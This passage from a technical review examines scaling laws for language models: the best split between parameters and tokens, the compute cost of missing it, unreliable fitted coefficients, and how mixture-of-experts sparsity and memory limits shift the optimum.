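| Add or subtract 4 to 40 million | α ranges from 0.199 to 0.481 | Rises with compute after adding, falls after subtracting |
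| Stretch or squeeze the spread between small and large models | α falls or rises in proportion | Falls with compute after stretching, rises after squeezing |
| Add random errors | All constants become less certain | Rises, with an uncertainty range about ten times as wide |

The paper concludes that the rule of 20 is durable, which is true for modest errors in the parameter counts. A large error that changes every count by the same percentage keeps the best ratio constant as compute grows but moves it away from 20, so counts that were all twice too high would give a ratio of about 10. Adding a constant to every count also makes the ratio drift with compute, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones, and DeepMind's smallest model had only about 44 million parameters. With every tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio would halve if α were 0.199 and β about 0.366,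 and would rise by more than a third if α were 0.481. Leaving out an embedding table produces an error much like adding a constant.

The study also reused a single set of runs, with the same training text, architecture and tuning throughout, so its results cover mistakes in counting but do not show whether 20 is right for a different model or mix of text.

### What a wrong split costs

A shift in the optimum matters only if training away from it wastes a lot of compute. With compute fixed, a tokens-per-parameter ratio four times the optimum means training on twice the best number of tokens with half the best number of parameters. At twice the optimal ratio, tokens are 1.41 times too high and parameters 1.41 times too low. The table applies this to the 10^24 FLOP example, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the compute budget that a developer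 could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (4 times too high) | 48 billion | 3.48 trillion | 0.0044 | 16% |
| 36 (2 times too high) | 68 billion | 2.46 trillion | 0.0011 | 4% |
| 18 (best) | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (2 times too low) | 136 billion | 1.23 trillion | 0.0011 | 4% |
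| 4.5 (4 times too low) | 192 billion | 0.87 trillion | 0.0044 | 16% |

The penalty is nearly the same in both directions and grows with the square of the error on a logarithmic scale, so it is four times as large for an error of a factor of four as for a factor of two. The theoretical paper *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) derives quadratic bounds on this penalty for a more general family of laws.

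The Llama 3 comparison gives a similar figure. Using 60% too many tokens makes the ratio of tokens to parameters 2.6 times too high, which would waste 7% to 8% of the compute according to the constants in the table. From their surface fit to Meta's data, Czech and colleagues estimate the waste at 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Both estimates come from fitted curves, since nobody has trained models at that scale with several splits between parameters and tokens.

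When the optimum is flat, missing it adds little loss, but locating it is hard. The gap in loss between 18 and 36 tokens per parameter is 0.0011, so a learning rate slightly off its best value, or ordinary variation between runs, can easily put the lowest measured loss at the wrong size. Researchers therefore fit a curve through many runs instead of picking the one with the lowest loss.

### Coefficients that trade off

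A constant in a scaling law is identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. A law can fit well even when its constants are not identifiable. Suppose researchers vary only model size, from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, and the true size term is 482/N^0.348 above a floor of 1.817. A law with a floor 0.05 lower and a size term of 155/N^0.287 differs from the true one by at most 0.0035 in loss across this range, which is about the penalty for a fourfold error in the ratio. At 1 trillion parameters, the two differ by 0.026. A continuous line of combinations between these two fits the data about as well, and such a line is called a ridge.

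The choice of constants along this ridge also affects the split. With β at 0.366, the best ratio falls by 6% for every tenfold increase in compute under the first set of constants and by 24% under the second. After a thousandfold extrapolation, the two recommended ratios differ by about a factor of two, and according to the previous table, an error of that size wastes roughly 4% of the compute.

Predictions of the loss itself are much less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted each in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. Equally good fits to the same runs disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this disagreement came from poor searching,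 because the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in a simulated example, *Ambiguous Fits* found two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, that still disagreed by a factor of 75. Near the floor the loss falls so slowly that a tiny difference in its predicted level means a huge difference in predicted compute.

Adding more variables to the law makes ridges more likely. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained about 150 MoE models at Amazon and fitted this formula:

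L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ × N_tot^γ × G^η) + e

Here S is sparsity counted by parameters, 1 − N_act/N_tot. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. The fit gave these values:

| Coefficient | What it belongs to | Value | 95% interval | Does the data fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | Tokens, exponent | 0.207 | 0.206 to 0.208 | Yes |
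| η | Expert size, exponent | 0.951 | 0.911 to 0.954 | Yes |
| b | Tokens, multiplier | 88.3 | 87.8 to 89.9 | No |
| a | Total parameters, multiplier | 8.46 | 8.24 to 8.85 | No |
| α | Total parameters, exponent | 0.105 | 0.104 to 0.106 | No |
| c | Sparsity, multiplier | 0.183 | 0.181 to 0.184 | No |
| λ | Sparsity, exponent | 0.125 | 0.119 to 0.138 | No |
| j | Combined term, multiplier | 0.712 | 0.710 to 0.713 | No |
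| δ | Combined term, sparsity exponent | 0.557 | 0.550 to 0.577 | No |
| γ | Combined term, size exponent | 0.170 | 0.167 to 0.174 | No |
| e | Constant | 0.313 | 0.307 to 0.316 | No |

The narrow intervals for the other nine coefficients are misleading because the team got them by refitting the law 500 times to slightly altered data, starting each time from the solution it already had. When it ran 400 new searches from other starting points, it found a wide ridge of solutions with nearly equal error. β and η vary little along the ridge because tokens and expert size each appear in only one term, where no other coefficient can make up for a change in the exponent.

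The ridge may also explain the low floor. For a dense model with unlimited parameters and tokens, this law gives a loss of about 0.50, against 1.82 in the refitted DeepMind law. The two groups used different text, but the trade-off between floor and exponent would also produce a very low floor paired with a very small exponent for size.

A coefficient can be misleading even when the data determine it well. With η at 0.951, the predicted loss keeps falling as the experts get smaller, but in the actual runs the loss stopped falling at G = 4 and was flat or slightly worse at G = 8. The fit also covers only budgets up to 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute in a 10^24 FLOP run.

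### How much to trust small runs

A good fit needs repeated training runs, which small models make practical. When parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

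Small models also need more tries to find good training settings. The team trained models with randomly chosen values for the learning rate and other hyperparameters, and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. They estimate that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter falls to one as models grow. If researchers try the same short list of settings at every size, small models will tend to end up further from their best loss than large ones, which tilts the fitted curve.

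The team fitted its law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it by predicting the loss at 268 million. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and token count cut the squared error of that prediction by 50%, and reducing the learning rate toward the end of training cut it by 98%. Porian and colleagues had found that the same reduction had little effect on the exponent of the best model size, which can stay the same even when every loss changes.

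With enough tuning, small runs can predict the loss of a model about ten times larger, but the method is unreliable beyond that. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data but gave widely different estimates of the irreducible loss, and that estimate determines the prediction at large scale.

The assumption about irreducible loss can even decide which of two designs looks better. The team compared transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each layer's main computations (pre-norm) with ones that do it afterwards (post-norm). When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the fits predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond the experiments, but with a shared value pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they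 tested and was easier to tune.

### Signs of a bad fit

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that routine choices in training and fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. Good fit statistics are not much reassurance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports fits that explain at least 98% of the variation, with exponents known to within 0.001. Its authors still expect larger errors from tuning, from the data and from the irreducible loss they chose. Four problems leave visible signs:

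- The compute range is too narrow. The constants change when researchers drop the smallest or largest budget and fit again. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that its constants were sensitive to this choice in nearly all of its fits.

- The researchers did not retune the learning rate. The best split then drifts as compute grows, instead of following one exponent. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* shows mathematically that a frozen learning rate is enough to cause this. Sarkar and colleagues avoided a separate search for each run by testing a few learning rates on a pilot set of models and fitting a rule to the best ones. Their rule lowers the learning rate by 37% for every tenfold increase in compute.

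- The coefficients trade off. Searches from different starting points return different constants with almost the same error. Because the predictions diverge only outside the data, a single best fit hides the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest loss predicted by any near-best fit. It divides the possible constants into regions and discards each region that it can prove contains no good fit.

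- The error on held-out runs grows with size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises researchers to leave some budgets out of the fit, predict them, and check whether the errors look random. Errors that all lean one way suggest that the formula is missing something. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to the cheaper runs in a published collection called Farseer and predicted the 112 most expensive ones. Near the best ratio, the standard law with separate terms for size and tokens was off by 3.47% on average, while a law that couples the two was off by 0.88%. On a loss of 2, an error of 3.47% is about 0.07, or 16 times the penalty for a fourfold mistake in tokens per parameter. An equal error at every ratio would leave the optimum where it is, but the standard law's error varied strongly with the ratio.

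## How mixture-of-experts models shift the optimum

Adding experts affects both the loss due to limited model size and the loss due to limited training data in the scaling law. The extra weights let the model store more of what it learns, which lowers the loss due to size. But each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so the model may need more tokens to benefit from the extra weights. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how far this moves the best split between active parameters and tokens, and whether the benefit of adding experts lasts as compute budgets grow.

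### Whether the advantage fades with scale

The first large study found that it fades. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, most of them with 2 to 512 experts in each MoE layer. They compared three ways of assigning tokens: a learned router that spreads tokens evenly among experts, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based on the token itself. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. The losses followed

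log L = a log N_act + b log Ê + c (log N_act)(log Ê) + d

Here Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. The constant b is negative, so experts lower the loss, but c is positive, so they help less in larger models. With the constants for the evenly spreading router, 128 experts lower the loss by about 16% in a model with 15 million active parameters and by about 10% in one with 1.3 billion. If the trend continues, the benefit reaches zero at 937 billion active parameters for this router, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two methods. Clark and colleagues warned that these cut-offs depend heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise as it increases. A model with 937 billion active parameters trained on 130 billion tokens would have about one token for every seven parameters.

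Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the number of tokens vary. They trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. In the MoE models, each MoE layer stored 64 times as many expert weights as a token used. The team also changed the size of the experts. Splitting each expert into G smaller ones, and sending each token to G of them, leaves the number of active parameters the same but gives the router more combinations to choose from. Their law is

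L = L_inf + (a + g/G^γ)/N_tot^α + b/D^β

For the MoE models, α was 0.115 and β was 0.147. For dense models, they were 0.126 and 0.127. The team then searched for the lowest loss at each budget, counting the router's own compute, which grows with the number of experts:

| Active parameters | Tokens | Best G | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.4 billion | 8 | 2.95 × 10^18 | 44 |
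| 1 billion | 28.9 billion | 16 | 1.93 × 10^20 | 29 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 32 | 6.46 × 10^21 | 20 |
| 70 billion | 941 billion | 32 | 4.16 × 10^23 | 13 |
| 1 trillion | 7.94 trillion | 64 | 4.97 × 10^25 | 8 |

By this law, an MoE trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and the factor exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOP. The MoE experiments used at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOP each, so the 40-fold figure is an extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the compute tested.

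Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier result to undertraining. If the number of tokens stays fixed while models grow, both kinds of model eventually have far too few tokens, and this hurts MoE models more. The mechanism is reasonable, but their constants do not reproduce the reversal. At 130 billion tokens, the loss due to limited training is 0.72 for the MoE and 1.04 for the dense model. The dense model's advantage in the size term never exceeds 0.05, so their scaling law predicts a lower loss for the MoE at every size.

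The predicted cut-off may be due more to the formula that Clark and colleagues used, which has no irreducible loss. As models improve, dense and MoE losses approach the same floor, so the percentage gap between them shrinks even if the MoE keeps saving the same share of compute. A formula without a floor extrapolates that shrinking gap until it crosses zero. The cut-off also depended on the routing method, and was eleven times as high for the best method as for the worst.

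### One law for dense and MoE models

Much of the same Polish group then fitted dense and MoE models together. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used over 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each token went to one expert, and each expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. The team varied the number of experts from 1, which is a dense model, to 32. The law is

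L = a × Ê^δ × N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + L_inf

In this formula α and β are negative, because they sit on top instead of in a denominator. Ê is again an adjusted number of experts, which rises from 2.07 for a dense model toward a ceiling of 290. The logarithms in the exponents let the number of experts change how quickly each kind of loss falls. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to the ordinary dense law, with N_act in place of N and these constants:

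| Experts | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | 0.182 | 54.0 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 0.168 | 119.9 | 0.234 |
| 32 | 16.5 | 0.156 | 234.7 | 0.265 |

L_inf is 1.364 throughout. More experts lower A, so limited size adds less to a small model's loss. They also raise B, which increases the loss when tokens are scarce, and raise β, which makes the loss fall faster as tokens are added. Compared with a dense model, a model with 32 experts has a higher loss due to limited training below about 2 billion tokens and a lower one above that.

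The formulas for the best N and D therefore still apply. Ludziejewski and colleagues give these optima, with parameters and tokens in billions:

| Experts | N_act at 10^20 FLOP | D at 10^20 | N_act at 10^21 | D at 10^21 | N_act at 10^22 | D at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 33.0 | 17.4 | 96.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 4.4 | 38.0 | 15.8 | 105.4 |
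| 8 | 0.99 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 44.3 | 14.4 | 115.8 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 51.2 | 13.2 | 126.5 |
| 32 | 0.669 | 24.9 | 2.85 | 58.4 | 12.2 | 136.9 |

At every compute budget, a model with more experts should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. At 10^20 FLOP, using 32 experts instead of a dense model reduces the best active size by about 60% and raises the best number of tokens by about 160%. The 32-expert model has about 12 billion total parameters, seven times as many as the dense model, and trains on about 2 tokens per total parameter, compared with the dense model's 5.7.

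The law also shows how much compute the extra experts save. A dense model would need about 2.9 times as much compute to match a 32-expert model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and 3.4 times as much at 10^22 FLOP. As long as the developer adjusts the split, adding experts keeps lowering the loss until memory or the cluster sets a limit.

The team tuned the learning rate for this comparison and fitted a rule that lowers it as experts are added. Under this rule, a model with 32 experts uses about 42% of the rate of a dense model with the same active size. Without the adjustment, the rate chosen for 32 experts was clearly too high. The scaling law's typical error was 0.0039 on the 30 runs with the lowest losses, which were held out of the fit.

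The dense optimum in the table is only about 5 to 6 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20. The training text, tuning and counting method all differ from DeepMind's, and any of them could change this ratio. Comparing MoE with dense models within one study removes part of that problem, since both share the same text and similar tuning.

### Extending the law past its data

At 10^20 FLOP, the best 32-expert model trains on 37.2 tokens per active parameter, 6.5 times as many as the best dense model's 5.7. The ratio falls to 4.0 at 10^21 FLOP and 2.4 at 10^22. The first three rows of the next table come from the published optima. The last two are calculated from the fitted constants, an extrapolation that Ludziejewski and colleagues do not make.

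| Budget (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter, dense | Tokens per active parameter, 32 experts | MoE figure divided by dense figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5.7 | 37.2 | 6.5 |
| 10^21 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 4.0 |
| 10^22 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| 10^23 (extended) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| 10^24 (extended) | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.87 |

The factor drops by 40% with every tenfold increase in compute and falls below 1 at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the law, a 32-expert model beyond that point should train on fewer tokens per active parameter than a dense one. This reversal has no apparent basis in how experts learn, since each expert would still train on only a small part of the text.

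The best ratio of tokens to active parameters changes as (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)). That power is −0.04 for the dense model, so the ratio barely changes with compute, but it is −0.26 for 32 experts, so the ratio falls steeply. The steep fall depends on the gap between α = 0.156 and β = 0.265, which the team estimated from small models. Its largest run with 32 experts had 321 million active parameters and 16 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. So even the published optimum for 32 experts at 10^20 FLOP is an extrapolation, and the crossing point is at about 17,000 times the compute of the largest run.

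The predicted saving in compute varies much less with scale than the recommended token ratio. The saving rises from 2.9 times at 10^20 FLOP to 4.1 times at 10^24, while the token ratio goes from far above the dense one to slightly below it. A forecaster could use this law with some confidence to predict that MoE models save compute at 10^24 FLOP, but should not use it to predict how many tokens they need.

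### Equal-compute surfaces

Abnar and colleagues at Apple fitted a separate loss surface at each of several compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, instead of choosing one formula for the whole range. At each budget, they trained models with different total sizes and with 0 to 98% of the experts idle on each token. The fitted surface estimates the loss for any combination of size and sparsity at that budget, and is the three-dimensional version of the U-shaped curves used for dense models. It is a quadratic in the logarithm of total parameters and in −log(1−S), where the sparsity S is the fraction of experts idle on each token.

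For any fixed sparsity, loss is U-shaped in model size, so there is a best size. As sparsity rises, the best total size grows, the best active size shrinks and the lowest loss falls. Loss fell about as steeply with sparsity at every budget over a thirtyfold range of compute, with no sign that the advantage fades. Curves fitted separately for each sparsity and budget, without the surface, showed the same trends. If total size is capped, however, the best sparsity is below the maximum, and very small models do best when dense.

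The appendix shows the savings only as plotted curves, so these figures are read by eye. A mixture-of-experts model needs about 3 times less compute than a dense model when one expert in eight is active, and about 6 times less when one in 32 is active. The best number of tokens per active parameter appears to rise by about the same factors.

The group also fitted a formula to models near their best size. It has the same terms as the Amazon law of Sarkar and colleagues, but counts sparsity by experts and leaves out the factor for expert size. Solving it for the best split gives a check on the readings. The table assumes that each token uses one expert as large as a full feed-forward network, and shows the results at 10^20 FLOP:

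| Experts in use | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute saved against dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 640 million | 26 billion | 41 | – |
| 1 in 8 | 450 million | 37 billion | 82 | 3.2 times |
| 1 in 32 | 390 million | 43 billion | 112 | 6.2 times |

The savings match the readings closely, but the token factors, 2.0 and 2.7, are much smaller. This is probably because the group fitted the formula to models that were already near the best size for their sparsity. Such runs are useful for estimating the loss a good model reaches, but locating the optimum also requires knowing what happens to a model with the wrong split, and they are poor evidence of that. The fit is also less reliable at extreme sparsity. It explained 99% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, but only 68% in the held-out runs with 98% sparsity.

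The two methods may also disagree about the trend. The formula's factor for one expert in 32 falls from 2.7 to 1.3 at 10^22 FLOP, and the factor in the joint law also falls. Abnar and colleagues report from the surfaces that the best active size falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets. If that holds in percentage terms, the factor would grow, but it may only mean that larger models lose more parameters in absolute numbers.

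### Efficiency leverage

A developer choosing between designs may care more about the compute saved than about the loss itself. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure this saving as efficiency leverage, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE needs to reach it. A leverage of 2 means that the MoE needs half the compute.

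The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. It first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each budget and found that MoE models prefer larger batches than dense ones. This fits the way they learn, because only part of each batch reaches any one expert. The team then changed one feature of the design at a time, at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, while keeping the compute per token constant:

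- **Share of experts in use.** The loss fell steadily as the team added idle experts, down to the lowest share it tried, 0.8%.
- **Size of experts.** Smaller experts helped up to a point, then hurt. The best were about one twenty-fourth as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network. When the router spread tokens unevenly, larger experts did better.
- **Shared experts.** A small number lowered the loss slightly, and one was enough at large budgets.
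- **Compute budget.** The leverage of any given design grew as the budget grew.

One formula for leverage combines the share of experts, their size and the budget. Its constants put the best expert size well outside the tested range, at less than half the width that did best in the experiments. The formula can still be accurate for designs like those tested, but it is unsuitable for finding the best expert size.

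Tian and colleagues tested the formula by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The MoE, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and used 13 of its 385 experts on each token. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and across a wide range of benchmarks the MoE averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. By the 6 × N_act × D shortcut, training took 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the MoE and about seven times as much, 3.7 × 10^22, for the dense model.

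This direct test, at more than ten times the scale of the fitted runs, is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to smaller runs. But neither model was trained compute-optimally. The dense model trained on 164 tokens per parameter and the MoE on about 1,170 per active parameter, both far above any estimate of the best ratio. The loss gap between the models also matters, because under the dense law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a change of 0.01 in loss at that size is worth about 15% of the parameters. The test therefore fits a leverage of roughly 6 to 8. The average scores also hide large differences between tasks. The dense model scored 48.0 on a set of hard reasoning problems where the MoE scored 35.7, and the MoE was 16 points ahead on one coding test.

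In preparatory work, the team fitted separate rules for the best split of compute between model size and training tokens, one for dense models and one for an MoE that used about 8% of its experts. Under both rules, model size and tokens grow at nearly equal rates, but the MoE is smaller and trained on more tokens at every budget. Dividing one rule by the other gives the MoE 2.4 times as many tokens per unit of compute per token as the dense model at 10^20 FLOP, and 3.2 times as many at 10^22 FLOP. The MoE's extra need for tokens therefore grows with the budget in this study, whereas it shrinks in the joint law.

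Krajewski and colleagues estimated a leverage of 20, but Tian and colleagues mostly found values below 10 at the budgets they tested. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's sparser design, its use of the same training settings at every scale, and its different range of expert sizes. The untuned settings are an especially likely cause, since dense models with poorly chosen settings would make the MoE look better than it is.

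### How much of the model should be active

Results from Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent and the University of Macau seem to contradict all of this. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, they ran 446 experiments and concluded that the best share of active parameters is 43% for a model with about 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. In the models in the first section's table, 3 to 19% of parameters are active.

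The law has two parts:

L = X × (1/N_tot^α + k/N_act^α + h × N_act/N_tot) + a/N_tot^α + c/N_act^α + b/D^β + L_inf

X = pK + q/K + mR² + nR

K is the number of experts each token uses, including shared ones, and R is the fraction of them that are shared. Compared with the earlier laws, this one adds shared experts and treats total size, active size and the number of active experts as separate variables. X is lowest at K = √(q/p), or about 7 experts, and R = 0.31, for any model size. Large MoE models often use 8 or 9 experts. Shared experts have little effect, and the loss hardly changes between R = 0.13 and R = 0.31. The average error on the team's runs was 0.0059, against 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two earlier laws refitted to the same data.

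The term h × N_act/N_tot produces the surprising optimum. To raise active size at a fixed total size, the team used fewer, larger experts. Past some point, the model has too few experts to specialize, and the loss rises. But total size and tokens were fixed in this comparison, so models with more active parameters also used more compute. The 20 to 43% range is therefore the best active share for a developer with a limit on total size and tokens but not on compute. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a ceiling and recommend 5 to 9% in practice, where another 1% of active parameters brings only a small gain.

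Holding compute fixed changes the answer much more. Putting D = C/(6 × N_act) into the law, for a model with a trillion total parameters, 7 active experts and R = 0.31, gives these optima:

| Budget (FLOP) | Best active parameters | Active share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3.2 billion | 0.3% | 530 billion |
| 10^24 | 51 billion | 5% | 3.3 trillion |

Each additional active parameter now means fewer tokens, so the best share is far below 20%. If total size is not fixed, increasing it lowers every term that contains it, so the predicted optimum moves toward ever larger and sparser models, as it does under the other laws. The table extrapolates far beyond the data, since the team fitted the law to models with at most 3.4 billion total parameters and checked it on models with up to 9 billion.

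For comparison, the joint law extended to 10^24 FLOP gives a 32-expert model about 220 billion active parameters and 750 billion tokens. The two laws' token counts for this budget differ by more than a factor of four, though the designs also differ and one has a fixed total size.

### Where the laws agree and conflict

When compute is fixed and total size can vary, each of the four later laws predicts lower loss for sparser models, at least over the range of sparsity tested. In the studies that varied the number of tokens, this advantage either held steady as the budget grew, as Abnar and colleagues found, or increased, as in the fits of Krajewski and colleagues, Ludziejewski and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues. The studies used different text, routers and expert sizes, so their agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one laboratory's choices.

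The studies disagree about the size of the saving and, more seriously, about how to split compute between model size and training tokens. The last two columns below give the best number of tokens per active parameter for an MoE, divided by the best number for a dense model in the same study. The ratios for Tian and colleagues use compute per token in place of active parameters.

| Study | Share of experts in use | Compute saved at 10^20 FLOP | Token factor at 10^20 | Token factor at 10^22 |
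|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1 in 64 | 20 times | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 2.9 times | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Abnar and colleagues, formula | 1 in 32 | 6.2 times | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Tian and colleagues | about 1 in 13 | mostly under 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Every figure in the last column is an extrapolation, because none of the fits included training runs above 10^21 FLOP. Under three of the laws, an MoE needs more tokens per active parameter than a dense model. In the fit by Krajewski and colleagues, it needs fewer, because their dense models do best with about 44 tokens per parameter at nearly every budget, while the MoE's best ratio starts near 44 and falls as the budget grows.

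The trends conflict because the exponents differ slightly. In the joint law, the dense ratio is nearly constant and the MoE ratio falls quickly. In the rules of Tian and colleagues, the dense ratio falls by about 18% for every tenfold increase in compute and the MoE ratio by only about 4%, so the gap widens. The choice of compute range, tuning or formula can easily change an exponent by a few hundredths, which is enough to turn one pattern into the other.

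A developer planning an MoE at 10^24 FLOP therefore cannot take a token factor from any of these studies. Extrapolated to that budget, the joint law gives 0.87 and the rules of Tian and colleagues give 4.3. Equal-compute runs on the developer's own design and text, at the largest test budget available, are a better guide.

Getting the split wrong wastes little compute compared with what experts save. Under the joint law, a 32-expert model trained at the dense model's ratio of tokens to active parameters would waste about 17% of its compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4% at 10^22. At 10^24, a fourfold error in either direction would waste about 10%. Using 32 experts saves between two-thirds and three-quarters of the compute a dense model would need.

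## Choosing sparsity under memory, hardware and serving limits

The number of experts matters more than the exact split between model size and training tokens, but a compute budget alone cannot determine that number because idle weights add no FLOPs. Memory for storing the weights, the speed of real clusters and the cost of serving users limit it.

### Why the best sparsity sits at the edge of the data

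The scaling law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted at Amazon shows the problem. The table uses their published constants to give the best model at each sparsity for a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Sparsity is counted by parameters, and each expert is a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network.

| Sparsity | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
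| 70% | 8.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 220 billion | 1.702 |
| 90% | 18 billion | 1.8 billion | 300 billion | 1.652 |
| 96% | 35 billion | 1.4 billion | 390 billion | 1.621 |
| 98% | 59 billion | 1.2 billion | 470 billion | 1.604 |
| 98.5% | 73 billion | 1.1 billion | 500 billion | 1.599 |

Each step down the table lowers the loss and adds stored weights, which do not count toward the compute budget. The team found the same steady fall in loss at every budget it checked between 3 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The best sparsity was always the highest one allowed, so 90% would have looked best in a study that stopped there.

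With these constants, the formula reaches its minimum near 99.4% sparsity and then rises, but the sparsest run in the study was at 98.1%. Sarkar and colleagues note that the steep rise near 100% is built into the formula and that only runs near 99.9% could measure it. Most of the coefficients also trade off against one another, so the position of the minimum means very little.

### A limit on memory

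Ludziejewski and colleagues look for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of training compute, as is usual, but also cap the number of parameters a model can store. Under this cap, adding experts divides the same weights into more pieces, so fewer weights are active for each token. Each token then takes less compute, and the same training compute covers more tokens. This helps when the loss due to limited training is large and hurts when the model has already seen plenty of text.

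A cap of 7 billion total parameters shows both cases. In their models, the feed-forward network has about nine weights for every four in attention, so a model with 8 experts and 7 billion total parameters uses about 1.2 billion on each token. The constants for dense and 8-expert models in the joint law give these losses:

| Budget (FLOP) | Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to limited training | Total loss |
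|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Dense | 5.7 billion | 29 billion | 0.510 | 0.468 | 2.342 |
| 10^21 | 8 experts | 1.2 billion | 139 billion | 0.651 | 0.296 | 2.311 |
| 10^23 | Dense | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.491 | 0.197 | 2.052 |
| 10^23 | 8 experts | 1.2 billion | 13.9 trillion | 0.651 | 0.101 | 2.115 |

At the smaller budget, the best dense model does not fill the memory, and the mixture-of-experts model performs better. At the larger budget, the memory cap keeps the dense model far below its best size. It already has over 300 training tokens per parameter, so more text helps little, and it is best to use every stored weight on every token.

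The full calculation also counts the key-value cache, the keys and values that a model keeps for every earlier token while it writes. The cache holds 2 × T × layers × width numbers for T tokens. With 16,384 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it takes 8.6 GB at two bytes per number, a third of the memory of a good consumer graphics card. Allowing for a cache of about that many tokens, Ludziejewski and colleagues give these best numbers of experts:

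| Training budget (FLOP) | 24 GB (one RTX 4090) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The best number of experts rises with memory and falls as the budget grows on the same machine. The lower rows extrapolate thousands of times beyond the runs used to fit the law, so the direction is more reliable than the numbers. The table assumes two bytes per weight. Storing weights in one byte nearly doubles the number that fit and moves a developer toward the next column. Developers who serve a model from several machines can fit even more weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need 3.2 TB at two bytes per weight, or five of the eight-GPU machines.

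The team tested the memory claim directly with dense, 2-expert and 4-expert models that all had 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. The MoE models used 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token, so they trained on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, which had already passed its compute-optimal number of tokens. This is good evidence, though only at a small scale, that MoE models can outperform dense ones with the same memory and training compute.

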